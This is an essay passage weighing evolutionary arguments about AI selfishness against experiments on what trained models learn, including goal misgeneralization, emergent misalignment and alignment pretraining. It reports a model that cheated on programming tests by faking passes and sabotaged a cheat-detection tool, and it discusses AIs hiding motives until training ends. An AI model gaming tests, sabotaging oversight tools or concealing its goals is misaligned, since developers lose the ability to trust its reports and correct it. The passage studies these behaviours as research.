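Training shapes one network at a time, but natural selection could also act on whole AI systems that compete with each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that companies and armies would keep and copy the most successful AIs, and that this selection tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AIs meet a minimal definition of natural selection, because they vary, pass on features to their successors and differ in success. But dogs also meet this definition, and breeders have made most of them gentle.

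Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not arise from models competing in the wild. An AI under human control could still be dangerous if, for example, an army bred it to kill. The two also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become selfish if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision.

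The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels found this too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry quotes their objection that developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Farmers mostly select for things like the taste of milk. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to evade control.

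An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to do this, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Their objection succeeds against Hendrycks, whose argument needs selection between AIs to create the selfishness. Hubinger and colleagues avoid it because they argue that ordinary training could give a single network the wrong goal, and that the network might then behave well until training was over.

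Breeding may still be a useful comparison for training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the 2025 book, proposes it in place of natural selection. Like developers, breeders have a purpose, watch the results and change their criteria. Muir's hens became much gentler within six generations, but as Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine*, dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of breeding. The comparison suggests that training would produce roughly what developers select for, with some dangerous exceptions, rather than the near-total failure that Yudkowsky and Soares infer from evolution.

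### Experiments on what trained systems learn

Researchers can now test the evolutionary argument directly on AI systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, so evolution was no longer the only known example of a process that selects for one goal and produces another.

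*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a larger experiment, on a language model. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained the model on real programming tasks where such cheating would earn a high score.

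The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

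Yudkowsky could not have known in 2007 that rewarding one narrow habit could change a model's behaviour so widely. The result supports his later claim that the score used to train a system does not determine which goals it learns. But the researchers had taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training. The model may also have been acting out a character who cheats, without having a single lasting goal.

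A further test suggests that something like this was happening. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect earlier in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect almost disappeared.

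In both experiments, the researchers rewarded almost the same behaviour twice, and what the model learned depended on what the behaviour seemed to mean. Evolution has no equivalent, because a gene spreads through its effects, and no explanation of why those effects are useful can change what it does. Nobody could have discovered from biology that the meaning of a rewarded behaviour matters, and it gives developers a way to influence a model's motives.

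Cameron Tice and colleagues reported stronger evidence against the pessimistic reading in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much the training text said about AIs behaving well or badly. Adding text about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding text about badly behaved AIs raised it. The effects shrank but persisted after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

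The result supports Pope's point that an AI can learn from descriptions of the conduct people want, whereas no human ancestor came across a description of genetic fitness. But these were small models answering test questions, so the result does not show that a powerful agent would stay well behaved under pressure.
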